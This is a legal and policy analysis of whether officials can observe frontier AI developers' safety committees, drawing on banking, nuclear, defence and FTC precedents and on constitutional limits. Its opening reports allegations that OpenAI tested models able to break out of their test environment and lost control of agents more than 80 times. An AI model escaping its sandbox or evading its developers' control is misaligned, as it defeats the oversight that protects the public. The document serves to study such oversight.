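California sued the foundation and the company on 16 November. Attorney General Bonta alleged in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could break out of, and had misled the public about its safeguards. He also said OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that this figure comes from the company's own reports and does not mean 80 confirmed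 attacks on outsiders.

Bonta's complaint suggests that the channel had not given him the information he wanted. He alleged that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and had refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If he is right, neither more than a year of scheduled contact nor compulsory demands had produced a full account of the company's most serious safety failures. OpenAI disputes his portrayal. A spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had investigated openly and would continue to engage constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

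The lawsuit makes two claims, one under California's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance. Neither is for breach of the memorandum. The claims apply directly to the company and let Bonta seek court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. The memorandum would have been a weaker basis because it sets no penalties and has no specific rules for testing models. The lawsuit also puts Bonta in the unusual position of asking a court to penalise a foundation whose charitable assets he is responsible for protecting.

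The attorney general would also need people who can interpret better information. The foundation pays for his experts only when they review the corporate changes covered by the 21-day notice. Bonta has to use his own staff or budget for a quarterly meeting about a model's behaviour. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reported that his office was building expertise through an AI oversight programme.

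### A federal adviser on the committee

Christiano's appointment could give the impression that the federal government now has a seat on the SSC. He is a prominent safety researcher who led OpenAI's alignment work from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and went on to work at CAISI, the federal testing centre.

The two main accounts of his appointment differ. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* places him on the boards of both the company and the nonprofit and refers to his federal job in the past tense. The OpenAI Foundation announced him as one of its directors, a member of the SSC and a non-voting observer on the company's board, and described him as still a senior technical adviser to the federal centre. The foundation made the appointment, so its account is more reliable.

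The foundation appointed Christiano, and his duties as a director are to the foundation and its mission. He does not represent the government in either role at OpenAI. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the federal centre nominated him, can instruct him or will receive reports from him.

His federal job limits what he can do with the information. Under 18 U.S.C. § 208, it is a crime for a federal executive-branch employee to participate personally and substantially in a government matter that would affect the financial interests of an organisation he serves as a director. The foundation's stake in OpenAI gives it a clear interest in, for example, a government evaluation of an OpenAI model. Agencies can grant waivers, but an employee normally complies by recusing himself from the matter.

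The foundation says that in his advisory role, Christiano will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. These include evaluations of other developers' models, whose results could also affect OpenAI's business. Federal ethics rules also forbid him to use non-public government information for OpenAI's benefit. Another criminal statute, section 205, limits when federal employees can represent private organisations before the government, though its restrictions are narrower for some part-time advisers.

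Recusal leaves Christiano free to vote on the SSC, where his knowledge of model testing should be useful, but it bars him from acting, in his federal job, on anything he learns there about OpenAI. To have an official observe the committee on its behalf, the federal centre would have to choose somebody else and ask OpenAI to let that person in.

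## In which industries does the law already let a supervisor attend board or safety-committee meetings?

Banking supervisors have the clearest rights to attend. German, Austrian and Indian law each let a public official sit in on a bank's directors' meetings and speak. Nuclear regulators have some access to the committees that review safety, mainly through the committees' records and inspectors who work at the plant. In defence contracting, and in a large privacy settlement with Facebook, American agencies had the company put approved or independent people on a board committee and collected reports, but did not ask for a seat themselves.

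### Banking laws that name the meeting

Section 44(4) of the German Banking Act lets the financial regulator, BaFin, send representatives to a bank's shareholder meetings and supervisory board meetings. The bank must let them attend and speak. German banks normally have both a management board, which runs the bank, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The power does not cover management board meetings.

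Section 44(5) lets BaFin require the bank to call such a meeting and put particular items on the agenda, so BaFin can make directors discuss a problem it thinks they are avoiding in front of an official. BaFin does not need to suspect anything first, though German administrative law requires any such step to be proportionate. BaFin's representatives have no vote and cannot block a decision at the meeting. Section 9 of the Act binds BaFin's staff to secrecy, so the public rarely learns which meetings they have attended.

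BaFin has to decide to attend, but in Austria attendance is automatic. The finance minister appoints a state commissioner and a deputy to every bank with total assets above €1 billion. The threshold was €375 million for years before a reform, according to an Austrian Parliament document. Commissioners act on behalf of the Financial Market Authority (FMA), which supervises Austrian banks, and take instructions only from it. All savings banks and some specialised firms, such as investment fund managers, also have commissioners, as the FMA's *Co-operation with State Commissioners* explains.

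Under section 76 of the Austrian Banking Act, reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 76 BWG Staatskommissär*, a commissioner serves for up to five years, and the minister can renew the appointment. A commissioner cannot belong to a governing body of the bank or its group, or depend on or compete with either of them. Commissioners must have relevant expertise and keep it current through training. The finance ministry pays them and charges the bank a yearly flat fee.

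The bank must invite the commissioner and the deputy, in good time, to its shareholder meetings and to meetings of its supervisory board, its audit committee and any other supervisory-board committee that can make decisions. It must send them the members' papers at least two banking days before the meeting and the minutes afterwards. Both officials may speak whenever they ask to. The list does not include the management board or committees that only give advice, so it would not cover a group like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is part of management and only advises.

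The commissioner's strongest power is to object to a decision. If, for example, a supervisory board approves a loan larger than the law allows, the commissioner must object immediately, state which rule the decision breaks and report to the FMA. The objection suspends the decision. The bank then has a week to ask the FMA to rule, and the objection lapses if the FMA does not rule within a week of receiving that request. If the FMA upholds the objection, the bank may not carry out the decision.

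This procedure also covers decisions that directors take in writing or at meetings abroad. They must tell the commissioner about these decisions at once, and the commissioner has two banking days to object in writing. An objection must be based on a law, another binding rule or an official order. A commissioner who thinks a lawful decision is unwise can say so at the meeting and report it, but cannot suspend it.

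The commissioner's inspection powers are also limited. Section 76 gives the commissioner access to the bank's files only as far as needed to decide whether to object. Austria's central bank carries out on-site inspections, and the FMA passes the findings to the commissioner. The commissioner sends the FMA a quarterly report and an annual report, including observations on how the bank governs itself. The commissioner must also warn the FMA immediately of facts suggesting that the bank can no longer meet its obligations to creditors. The FMA says that commissioners may not interfere in how a bank operates or sets its strategy.

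Because objections have such short deadlines, the commissioner or the deputy has to be available. In 2007 Austria's Administrative Court dealt with a case in which sudden ailments had kept both from meetings. The authority was entitled to conclude that this endangered the commissioner's task, according to the headnote in JUSLINE's *RS Vwgh 2007/5/30 2003/17/0081* (2007). A minister who considers removing a commissioner on this ground must decide only whether that person can still do the job properly, according to another JUSLINE headnote from the case. RegAlert's *Austrian Banking Act* (2026), a translation of the law as of March 2026, still has a separate article on the office.

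India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, has wider powers than either BaFin or the FMA's commissioners, but it has to justify using them. Section 36 of the Banking Regulation Act 1949 (India Code) lets it send officers to "watch the proceedings at any meeting" of a bank's board, or of any committee or other body the bank has set up. It can require the bank to let the officers speak, and the officers report back to the Reserve Bank. It can also order the board or committee to send an officer all notices and other communications about its meetings.

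The phrase "any other body" appears to include groups of managers as well as committees of directors. If an AI law copied the phrase, a company could not avoid observation, as it can under Austrian law, by moving the real decision from a board committee to a management group.

To use these powers, the Reserve Bank must issue a written order. It must be satisfied that the step is necessary in the public interest, in the interest of banking policy, or to stop the bank from being run in a way that harms the bank or its depositors. These grounds are broad, but at least one must apply. The order can set terms, such as how long the officers will attend.

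Under section 35 of the Act, Reserve Bank inspectors can also require directors and employees to produce documents and can question them on oath. The Reserve Bank could therefore do what the regulator in the running example wants, which is to attend a committee's meeting, read its minutes and question its chair, although it would need to use two different sections.

Section 36AB lets the Reserve Bank go beyond observation and appoint additional directors in the interest of banking policy, the public, the bank or its depositors. Each term lasts up to three years, and the Reserve Bank can end it at any time. The Act protects these directors from liability for what they do in good faith in that role. Its provisions on appointment override company law and the bank's own contracts.

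In May 2019, the Reserve Bank used this power to appoint R. Gandhi, one of its former deputy governors, to the board of Yes Bank, a large private lender. It has also appointed serving officials. In December 2021, it put Yogesh Dayal, one of its chief general managers, on the board of RBL Bank for two years. It said it makes such appointments when a board needs closer support on regulatory and supervisory matters.

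If additional directors are not enough, Section 36ACA lets the Reserve Bank remove the whole board after consulting the government. The removal can last up to six months, extendable to a year in total, and the Reserve Bank can appoint an administrator who must follow its directions. The Reserve Bank removed Yes Bank's board in March 2020, less than a year after appointing Gandhi to it.

### Bank examiners without an express right to attend

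American bank supervisors probably see more of a large bank than BaFin's representatives do, but no federal statute expressly lets them attend board meetings. They rely on a general power to examine banks. Under 12 U.S.C. § 481, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, can make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. The OCC holds the visitorial power over national banks that was at issue in *Cuomo*.

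The OCC keeps examiners permanently at the largest banks, including about 65 at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. Examiners routinely read board minutes. Under OCC guidance, they also meet each bank's board, or a committee of it, at least once every supervisory cycle, usually to discuss their findings. At these meetings the directors are talking to the examiners, and they can hold their own discussion before the examiners arrive or after they leave.

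An examiner who wants to stay for that discussion can ask. The same examiners rate the bank's management, so the bank has good reason to agree, and its consent is less free than it looks. If a bank refused, the OCC could argue that directors' meetings are among "all the affairs of the bank". Congress's broad wording makes this argument stronger than the one available to a regulator that only has the power to obtain information. But the bank could reply that examining its affairs means looking at what it has done, and after *Loper Bright* a court would not have to defer to the OCC's reading.

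The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Regulation 1024/2013, which created this role, lets it demand documents, examine records, obtain explanations from staff, inspect premises and interview other people who consent. The articles granting these powers don't mention attending board meetings, but ECB supervisors do sit in on some as observers, as they did in 2015 during a review of how large banks govern themselves.

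Article 9 of the regulation also lets the ECB instruct national supervisors to use their powers under national law where it needs this for its own tasks. In Austria, the FMA passes information from state commissioners at the largest banks to the ECB through the joint teams that supervise those banks. The ECB can therefore benefit from an express right to attend meetings, even though its own regulation contains no such right.

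Examination powers work well for banks partly because nobody has needed to test their limits. A bank and its supervisor deal with each other every week, and a fight over one meeting would rarely be worth damaging that relationship. A new AI regulator could not assume the same cooperation, so it would need statutory wording that a court could apply the first time a developer tried to keep it out of a meeting.

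### Nuclear safety committees

A British nuclear operator's safety committee is more like an AI developer's safety committee than a bank's board is. Its members consider whether a technical proposal is safe before managers go ahead with it, while banks' boards mostly discuss money.

Operating a nuclear reactor in Great Britain requires a site licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches a standard set of conditions to each licence, and breaking one is a criminal offence. Condition 13 requires the operator to set up at least one nuclear safety committee and seek its advice on matters listed in the licence conditions, any other safety matter at the site that ONR specifies, and anything else the operator thinks the committee should see.

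The operator cannot form the committee until ONR has approved its terms of reference, and cannot change those terms without ONR's approval. The committee must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the operator's operations. At least five members, including an independent one, must attend each meeting. The operator sends ONR each member's qualifications and experience, and a member cannot stay on the committee if ONR tells the operator it does not agree to the appointment.

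Within 14 days of each meeting, the operator must send ONR a full and accurate record of what the committee discussed, including its advice. ONR can also require copies of the documents the committee considered. These requirements are stricter than those for ordinary board minutes. The committee can normally give advice only at a properly constituted meeting, but for urgent proposals the operator can use a quicker procedure that ONR has approved in advance.

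The committee's advice does not bind the operator, but an operator that intends to reject any part of it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. ONR therefore learns of the kind of disagreement a regulator would hope to observe by attending meetings. An AI developer's chief executive can currently overrule a management safety group without telling any public official.

ONR inspectors observe some meetings, although Condition 13 gives them no right to attend. Observing helps them judge whether members really challenge the operator. If an operator objected, the inspectors could rely on the Energy Act 2013, which lets them enter premises, take documents and require people to answer questions. A court would then have to decide whether a power to enter and ask questions includes a right to listen to a meeting, much as it would under the regulation in *Hoechst*. ONR has little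 reason to raise that question because it already receives the full record.

The requirement applies to every licensed site, whether or not ONR has concerns about it. Sizewell C, a planned power station in Suffolk, became subject to condition 13 when ONR licensed the site in May 2024, years before it would have a working reactor.

If the committee in the running example operated under condition 13, the regulator would have approved its remit and could have rejected its chair. The regulator would receive a full account of the release meeting two weeks later, but could not insist on attending. Two weeks may be soon enough for a power station still seeking permission to start, but the account is less useful if a company releases a model on the day of the meeting.

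In the United States, nuclear inspectors rely more on being on site, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at operating power plants. Under 10 CFR 50.70, licensees must let NRC representatives inspect their records, premises and activities related to the licence, as necessary for the purposes of the Atomic Energy Act. Licensees must also give the inspectors rent-free office space that is convenient to the plant and where they have privacy.

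The same rule entitles resident inspectors to "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees. They must still identify themselves and follow the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to, so inspectors can see how people work when they do not expect a visit.

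At nuclear plants, a committee of senior site staff typically examines proposed changes and unusual events, and a separate board, often with outside experts, reviews the operator's safety performance more broadly. The rule does not mention either group's meetings, but resident inspectors attend some of them, and NRC inspection reports record what they observed.

If an operator refused to let NRC inspectors attend a site committee meeting, the NRC would have a reasonable case for access. The committee's review of a plant modification is an activity related to the licence, and it takes place in a building where inspectors can move freely. The operator could argue that the rule gives inspectors the same access as regular employees, most of whom cannot attend closed meetings. The NRC's better argument is that the separate duty to permit inspection of "activities" has no such limit.

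The NRC has a weaker case for attending meetings of the company's board of directors. The board may meet in a different city from the plant, and much of what it discusses, such as finance, pay and strategy, has nothing to do with the licence. The NRC could ask for papers on matters that do, but claiming a right to attend the whole meeting would be a strained reading of the rule.

The details of the American rule may change, because President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to revise its regulations and issue final rules by November 2026.

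### Security committees at foreign-owned defence contractors

American defence agencies may want to buy from a company whose foreign owner could use its position to reach classified information. The government wants to prevent this, and an official observing board meetings might notice it happening but would not prevent it.

A company needs a facility clearance to work on classified contracts. Under 32 CFR 117.11, a company under foreign ownership, control or influence can get or keep a clearance only if it takes steps that satisfy the government. The steps depend on how much power the foreign owner has. For a small holding, a board resolution may be enough. If a foreign parent controls the company, the usual choice is between a special security agreement, which lets the parent keep some representatives on the board, and a proxy agreement or voting trust, which takes away most of the parent's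 say.

Under a special security agreement, the company must appoint outside directors, who must outnumber the foreign owner's representatives on the board. The outside directors must be US citizens living in the United States, have security clearances, and have no previous ties to the company or its foreign owner. The government must approve them.

The company must also set up a government security committee, which, despite its name, is a permanent committee of the company's own board. Its members are the outside directors and any directors who are also cleared company officers. Under the other two arrangements, proxy holders or trustees replace the outside directors. The committee makes sure that the company has and follows policies to protect classified and export-controlled information. The company's security officer advises the committee.

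No official sits on the committee, but the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which administers the system for most contractors, meets with it at least once a year to review how the agreement is working. The company also sends the agency an annual compliance report. BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of the British arms manufacturer, has operated under a special security agreement for years.

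The government has influence over these directors because it approves them and because the company needs a clearance. The directors still owe duties to the company, but under the agreement they must also protect classified information, even if the parent company objects. The OpenAI agreements give the attorneys general no comparable right to approve members of the Safety and Security Committee.

### Facebook's privacy committee

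The FTC created a similar committee at Facebook, now Meta, through a settlement announced in July 2019, which also included a $5 billion penalty. The FTC had alleged that Facebook broke a 2012 order by misleading users about how much control they had over their personal information. The new order took effect in April 2020, after a federal judge approved the settlement, and lasts for 20 years.

The FTC's order required Facebook to create an independent privacy committee of its board. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, who cannot be employees, and only a supermajority can remove them. The FTC wanted to reduce the control that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive and controlling shareholder, had over privacy decisions, so it made sure he could not dismiss the committee at will.

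An outside assessor, whom the FTC must approve, examines Meta's privacy programme and reports every two years. The assessor must do its own testing and sampling rather than rely mainly on what managers say. It also briefs the privacy committee every quarter. Mark Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must regularly certify that the company is complying.

The FTC has no right to attend the committee's meetings. It receives the assessor's reports and the certifications, and can demand further information, including through the discovery procedures available to parties in federal lawsuits. It can also interview employees who agree. It can request papers showing what the committee discussed, but only after the meeting.

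In May 2023 the FTC used evidence from this arrangement to propose tightening the order. It cited gaps and weaknesses that the outside assessor, not a director, had found in Meta's privacy programme. Among other things, the FTC wanted to stop Meta from making money from data about users under 18. Meta disputed the allegations.

The FTC relies on private individuals inside Meta and keeps the right to ask its own questions, as California does with OpenAI. But the FTC can seek penalties if Meta breaks the order, which makes the order easier to enforce than California's memorandum.

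### Where each right comes from

The legal source of a right determines how a company can resist it and which other companies it could apply to.

| Arrangement | Legal source | Can an official attend? | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Banking Act s. 44(4)–(5) | Statute | Yes, and may speak | BaFin's decision; no stated ground |
| Austria, Banking Act s. 76 | Statute | Yes, may speak and can suspend unlawful decisions | Automatic above €1 billion in assets, and for certain types of firm |
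| India, Banking Regulation Act s. 36 | Statute, applied by written order | Yes, and may speak | Public interest, banking policy, or harm to the bank or depositors |
| India, Banking Regulation Act s. 36AB | Statute, applied by written order | Yes, if the appointed director is an official | Interests of banking policy, the public, the bank or depositors |
| US bank examiners and the ECB | Statute, through general examination powers | No express right; some attend in practice | Routine supervision |
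| UK nuclear site licence condition 13 | Licence condition | No express right; full record within 14 days | Holding a site licence |
| US nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.70 | Regulation that binds licensees | No express right; inspectors have access to the site | Holding a licence or permit |
| US defence contractors, 32 CFR 117.11 | Regulation and an agreement with the government | No; approved private directors sit on the committee | Foreign ownership of a company that needs a clearance |
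| FTC order against Facebook | Settlement, made binding by an order | No; independent directors and an outside assessor | An alleged breach of an earlier order |

Only the three banking statutes expressly let an official attend meetings. Each grants this right separately from the power to demand information, which supports the argument that an information power alone does not include a right to attend.

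Banks and nuclear operators also need a licence, and frontier developers do not. Several of the powers above depend heavily on this difference.

Condition 13 applies only because the operator needs a nuclear site licence. The operator may not run the site without ONR's permission, so ONR can stop it from setting up a safety committee until ONR approves the committee's terms. The resident inspectors' access also follows from the reactor licence. That access suits an industry whose dangerous activity happens at a fixed place, whereas a frontier developer may train a model in one state, store it in several others and have its safety committee meet by video.

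A licence also gives the supervisor leverage over a firm that refuses access. A bank that repeatedly turned away the supervisor's representative would risk restrictions on its business and eventually the loss of its permission to take deposits. If a frontier developer refused to admit an official under a new statute, the regulator would have to rely on fines or a court order unless the statute gave it a stronger power. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, a fine as large as those in SB 53 might cost less than a delayed launch.

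The law can require a company to admit an official to its meetings without requiring it to hold a licence. Austria decides which banks must have a commissioner by the size of their balance sheets, and the commissioner's invitation, papers two days in advance and right to speak would work the same way at a company that needs no licence. In Germany, section 44(4) applies to some holding companies that own banks as well as to the banks. A legislature could use the computing power used in training to define which AI developers must admit an official, much as the American state laws already use it to define which companies they cover, subject to any rights that limit compelled access.

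The Austrian state commissioner's power to suspend a bank's decision by objecting to it would be harder to transfer to frontier AI. The commissioner can use this power because banking law contains many specific rules that a decision might break, such as limits on lending to a single borrower. Under the American state laws on frontier AI, an official who objected to a release could often argue only that the committee had misread the company's own framework.

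The defence model depends on a clearance, which some AI developers may need for classified government work. But the security committee is a response to foreign ownership, so a developer under American control would not have to create one. The government could ask for a similar committee as a term of a contract, but that term would bind only a developer that accepted the contract.

The FTC could try to reach a settlement with any developer within its jurisdiction, even one that needs no licence to operate. But it would need a credible allegation that the developer had broken the law, and the developer would have to agree to the terms. The FTC could not have required Facebook to set up a privacy committee without such an allegation. California and Delaware had leverage over OpenAI only because it was restructuring. A regulator can use neither route to attend meetings at a developer with no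 alleged violation and no pending deal.

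## Which constitutional rights limit compelled access?

A legislature could copy India's wording and let a regulator "watch the proceedings" of a frontier developer's safety committee, but the developer could still argue that the statute violates its constitutional rights. In the United States, it would rely on the Constitution's protections against unreasonable searches, uncompensated takings of property, and interference with speech and association. In Europe, it would rely mainly on the privacy of business premises and a limited right not to incriminate itself.

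No American or European court appears to have decided a case about compelled access to a company's committee meetings, so we can only predict how these rights would apply. Judging from existing rulings, an official could probably attend one meeting about a dangerous model if the company could take its objections to a judge first. A permanent seat would be harder to defend, especially in the United States.

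### Searches and prior review

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. The leading case began in September 1975, when a federal workplace safety inspector visited Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. A statute let inspectors enter workplaces without a warrant and question owners and employees in private. Nobody had complained about the company, which had come up in the agency's selection process. Its president, Bill Barlow, refused to let the inspector past the customer area without a warrant, and refused again after a court ordered him to admit the inspector.

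In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled five to three that an inspector needed a warrant or its equivalent if the business owner objected. Such a warrant is easier to get than one for a criminal search, because the agency does not have to show that anyone has probably broken the law. It can instead show that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how often each industry needs an inspection. The judge checks that the statute authorises the visit, and the owner learns from the warrant what the inspector may examine. The Court considered limits on the scope of a search particularly important for documents.

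The Court also rejected the argument that a business gives up its privacy by letting employees in. Employees may report what they see, but that does not entitle an inspector to enter and inspect. By the same reasoning, California's protection for employees who report on a safety committee would not weaken the company's right to keep officials out of the committee's meetings.

In 2003, a group of motel owners challenged a Los Angeles ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. The police could immediately arrest an owner who refused, and the penalty was up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down this part of the ordinance by five votes to four because it gave owners no opportunity for precompliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker reviews the demand before the owner faces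 a penalty. An officer could still issue a subpoena, usually a simple form, and an administrative law judge would have to rule only if the owner objected. An officer who reasonably suspected that the owner would alter the register in the meantime could guard it.

Neither case involved an official who openly sits in a meeting. But the Supreme Court has treated electronic eavesdropping on a private conversation as a search since *Katz v. United States* (1967), and an official whom a company admits under threat of a fine hears just as much. A court would therefore probably require either a warrant or precompliance review. Justice Scalia, who dissented in *Patel*, defended the ordinance partly because it covered only the register and did not let police enter any non-public area, so even he might have had doubts about giving an official a seat in a boardroom.

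### Is frontier AI a closely regulated industry?

The main exception to these rules covers "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect less privacy. In 1982, for example, police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn without a warrant. He had neither the licence nor the record of vehicles and parts that New York required. The officers copied identification numbers, found that some of the vehicles were stolen and arrested him.

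The Supreme Court upheld a warrantless inspection of a junkyard in *New York v. Burger* (1987) and set three conditions for such inspections in a closely regulated industry. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry. Warrantless inspections must be necessary for the regulation to work, as they were in *Burger* because stolen parts pass through junkyards quickly. The statute must also be an adequate substitute for a warrant, by making clear to owners that they face inspections and by limiting the time, place and scope of those inspections.

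A regulator could argue that frontier AI qualifies as a closely regulated industry despite being new. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about stone quarries, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the pervasiveness and regularity of regulation matter more than how long it has existed. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, inspectors could never enter a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power without a warrant. In *Patel* the Court distinguished hotels from closely regulated industries partly because hotels are not "intrinsically dangerous". A developer whose own tests have put a model at the critical threshold would struggle to argue that its product isn't dangerous either.

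For now, though, the company has the better argument. The *Patel* majority counted only four closely regulated industries in 45 years of decisions: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. The Court appeared to have narrowed the exception, Little concluded in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*. American laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to publish documents and send reports. They do not require a safety licence or regular government inspections, so developers have had little reason to expect visits from officials.

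A new federal statute could change that, but it is unclear how far a statute that authorises inspections can itself make an industry closely regulated. In *Patel*, the Court said Los Angeles had wisely not argued that the challenged ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated. In *Burger*, however, the licence, the record-keeping duty and the inspection power all came from the same section of New York law. A comprehensive AI licensing scheme would therefore have a reasonable chance of qualifying for the exception, but a right to attend meetings alone would not.

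Even if frontier AI qualified, the regulator would have to show that attending without a warrant was necessary. Junkyard inspections relied on surprise, but a committee knows when it will meet, and the regulator in the running example has asked in advance. The regulator's best argument is that the meeting might take place before a legal dispute is resolved, but judges can decide urgent applications within days and can issue a warrant without hearing the company first.

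New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992), so a New York law that relied on it could fail even if federal courts would uphold it.

Writing prior review into the statute is safer and would place little burden on the regulator. The warrant or order could name the meeting, the official and the agenda item, and specify whether the official may take notes. The company could ask a judge to refuse it on grounds such as that the statute did not cover the meeting or that the agency was punishing the company for criticising the government. If the judge needed more time, the statute could require the company to record the discussion and keep the recording sealed until the ruling, much as an officer could guard a hotel register. No court has approved that procedure, but it would preserve the evidence without letting the official hear it before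 the judge ruled.

### Property and the right of entry

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In 2021, in a suit brought by two agricultural businesses, the Supreme Court applied this rule to a California regulation that let union organisers onto farms to recruit workers. Organisers could enter for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cedar Point Nursery et al. v. Hassid et al* (2021).

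In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, the Court held 6–3 that the regulation was a taking. The right to keep people out is central to owning property, and California had given part of that right to the unions. The Court called this a "per se" taking, so the owners did not have to show how much the visits had cost them. The number and length of the visits affected only the amount of compensation.

A permanent observer seat looks similar, because it would give the official a right to enter a private room whenever the committee met. If the committee met for two hours every month, the official would be there for 24 hours a year, compared with a maximum of 360 for the union organisers. On the Court's reasoning, that difference would reduce only the compensation owed.

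The Court still left room for ordinary regulation. The government can make access a condition of a benefit, such as a permit or licence that requires the holder to allow reasonable health and safety inspections (JD Supra). The condition must be closely connected to the reason for regulating and roughly proportionate to it. OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* calls these tests "essential nexus" and "rough proportionality". The majority expected most health and safety inspections to pass them. Justice Breyer, dissenting, was less sure, and Legal Planet's *Supreme Court Finds California Labor Access Regulation Works* (2021) agreed that many common inspection programmes might now be open to challenge.

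Frontier developers do not need a safety licence, so a legislature would have to decide what benefit it was granting in return for access, and permission to do business would not be enough. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that raisin growers had to hand over part of their crop in return for being allowed to sell the rest. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because selling raisins was not a special privilege. It distinguished *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which a pesticide manufacturer had to submit safety data to register its product.

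A model that can break into well-defended computer systems is much more like a pesticide than a raisin. A statute would therefore have a good chance of surviving a constitutional challenge if it required developers to register such a model before release and made regulators' access to the relevant committee meeting a condition of registration. New York already requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or deploy a frontier model. That requirement might be a starting point for such a condition, though a court could object that a form with contact details has little to do with attending a meeting.

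The official could also attend by video, if the committee's members do. The rule in *Cedar Point* concerns physical entry, so a court would probably apply a more flexible test to a video link, weighing the economic harm and the purpose of the access requirement. Attending by video would help only with the property claim, because listening to a private conversation can be a search wherever the listener is.

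A successful property claim would not necessarily keep the official out of the meeting. Courts normally refuse to block a taking if the owner can sue for compensation, and the market value of the space one person occupies in a meeting room is small. A leak of the company's secrets could cost it much more, but how the law protects confidential information is a separate question.

### Speech and association

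In the 1950s, Alabama's attorney general tried to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, from the state. A state court ordered it to hand over the names of its Alabama members and fined it $100,000 when it refused. Members whose names became public earlier had lost their jobs and received threats. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously held that forcing the organisation to reveal its members' names would violate the members' freedom of association.

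The Court extended this protection in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to give the attorney general the names of their major donors. The state promised to keep the names confidential but had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 donor forms online. The Court struck down the requirement 6–3 for all charities, including those whose donors had nothing to fear. It held that such a requirement must be narrowly tailored to an important public interest. California had a real interest in preventing charity fraud, but it rarely used the forms to start investigations and could have asked for names when it needed them.

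In April 2026 the Supreme Court made it easier to challenge an official's demand early. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed donor information from First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a nonprofit. According to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026), the justices unanimously allowed First Choice to sue in federal court without waiting for a state court to enforce the subpoena. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) explain that the subpoena injured First Choice as soon as it was issued because it would deter donors. The Court did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful.

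In *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), King & Spalding expects the ruling to help companies that receive subpoenas or civil investigative demands that burden speech or association. A developer ordered by a state to admit an official to a board or safety committee meeting might therefore be able to challenge the order in federal court before the meeting. It would still have to explain how the order burdened its speech or association.

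A safety committee would have difficulty using the right of association to resist compelled access. Its members are directors reviewing a product, not people who might be persecuted for joining a cause, and courts give ordinary business relationships little protection under that right. The OpenAI Foundation could make a slightly better argument because it is a nonprofit with a mission. But its Safety and Security Committee reviews the work of a company that sells AI models, and judges would probably consider what the committee was discussing rather than the foundation's tax status.

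The company's most useful precedent on internal discussion is *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court let the organisers of a ballot campaign against same-sex marriage withhold private messages about strategy from their opponents in a lawsuit. It accepted that people would speak less freely if they expected opponents to read what they said. A safety committee could argue that its members would also speak less freely with an official in the room. But the court was protecting political activity, and discussing the results of a hacking test is not political. The company's objection would be much stronger if the committee were discussing how to lobby against an AI bill, and a careful statute would require the official to leave for that item.

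The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two California technology laws on this ground, in early rulings about whether the challengers were likely to win:

- *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law that made large social media companies report to the state on how they defined and moderated subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. California later settled the case and gave up those reports.
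- *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and give the assessment to the attorney general on request. The court did not think it mattered that the assessments would stay confidential.

These rulings threaten requirements for written reports more than requirements to let an official attend meetings. An official who only listens does not make the committee say anything, but a rule that made the committee write down its opinion of a model's social effects would resemble the California laws. Reports about safety are harder to separate from reports about speech for AI than for most products, because much of what a language model produces is text. A report on whether the model spreads disinformation would raise the same problem as in *X Corp.*, while a report on whether it can break into a power company's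 network is more like a safety test of a machine.

The government generally replies that it could not regulate commerce if every question to a company raised a free speech issue. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a state can require a business to include factual, uncontroversial information about its services in its advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not too burdensome. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court accepted that agencies may check whether a company is obeying the law and held that corporations cannot claim the same privacy as individuals. Bank examiners and workplace inspectors have relied on this latitude for decades.

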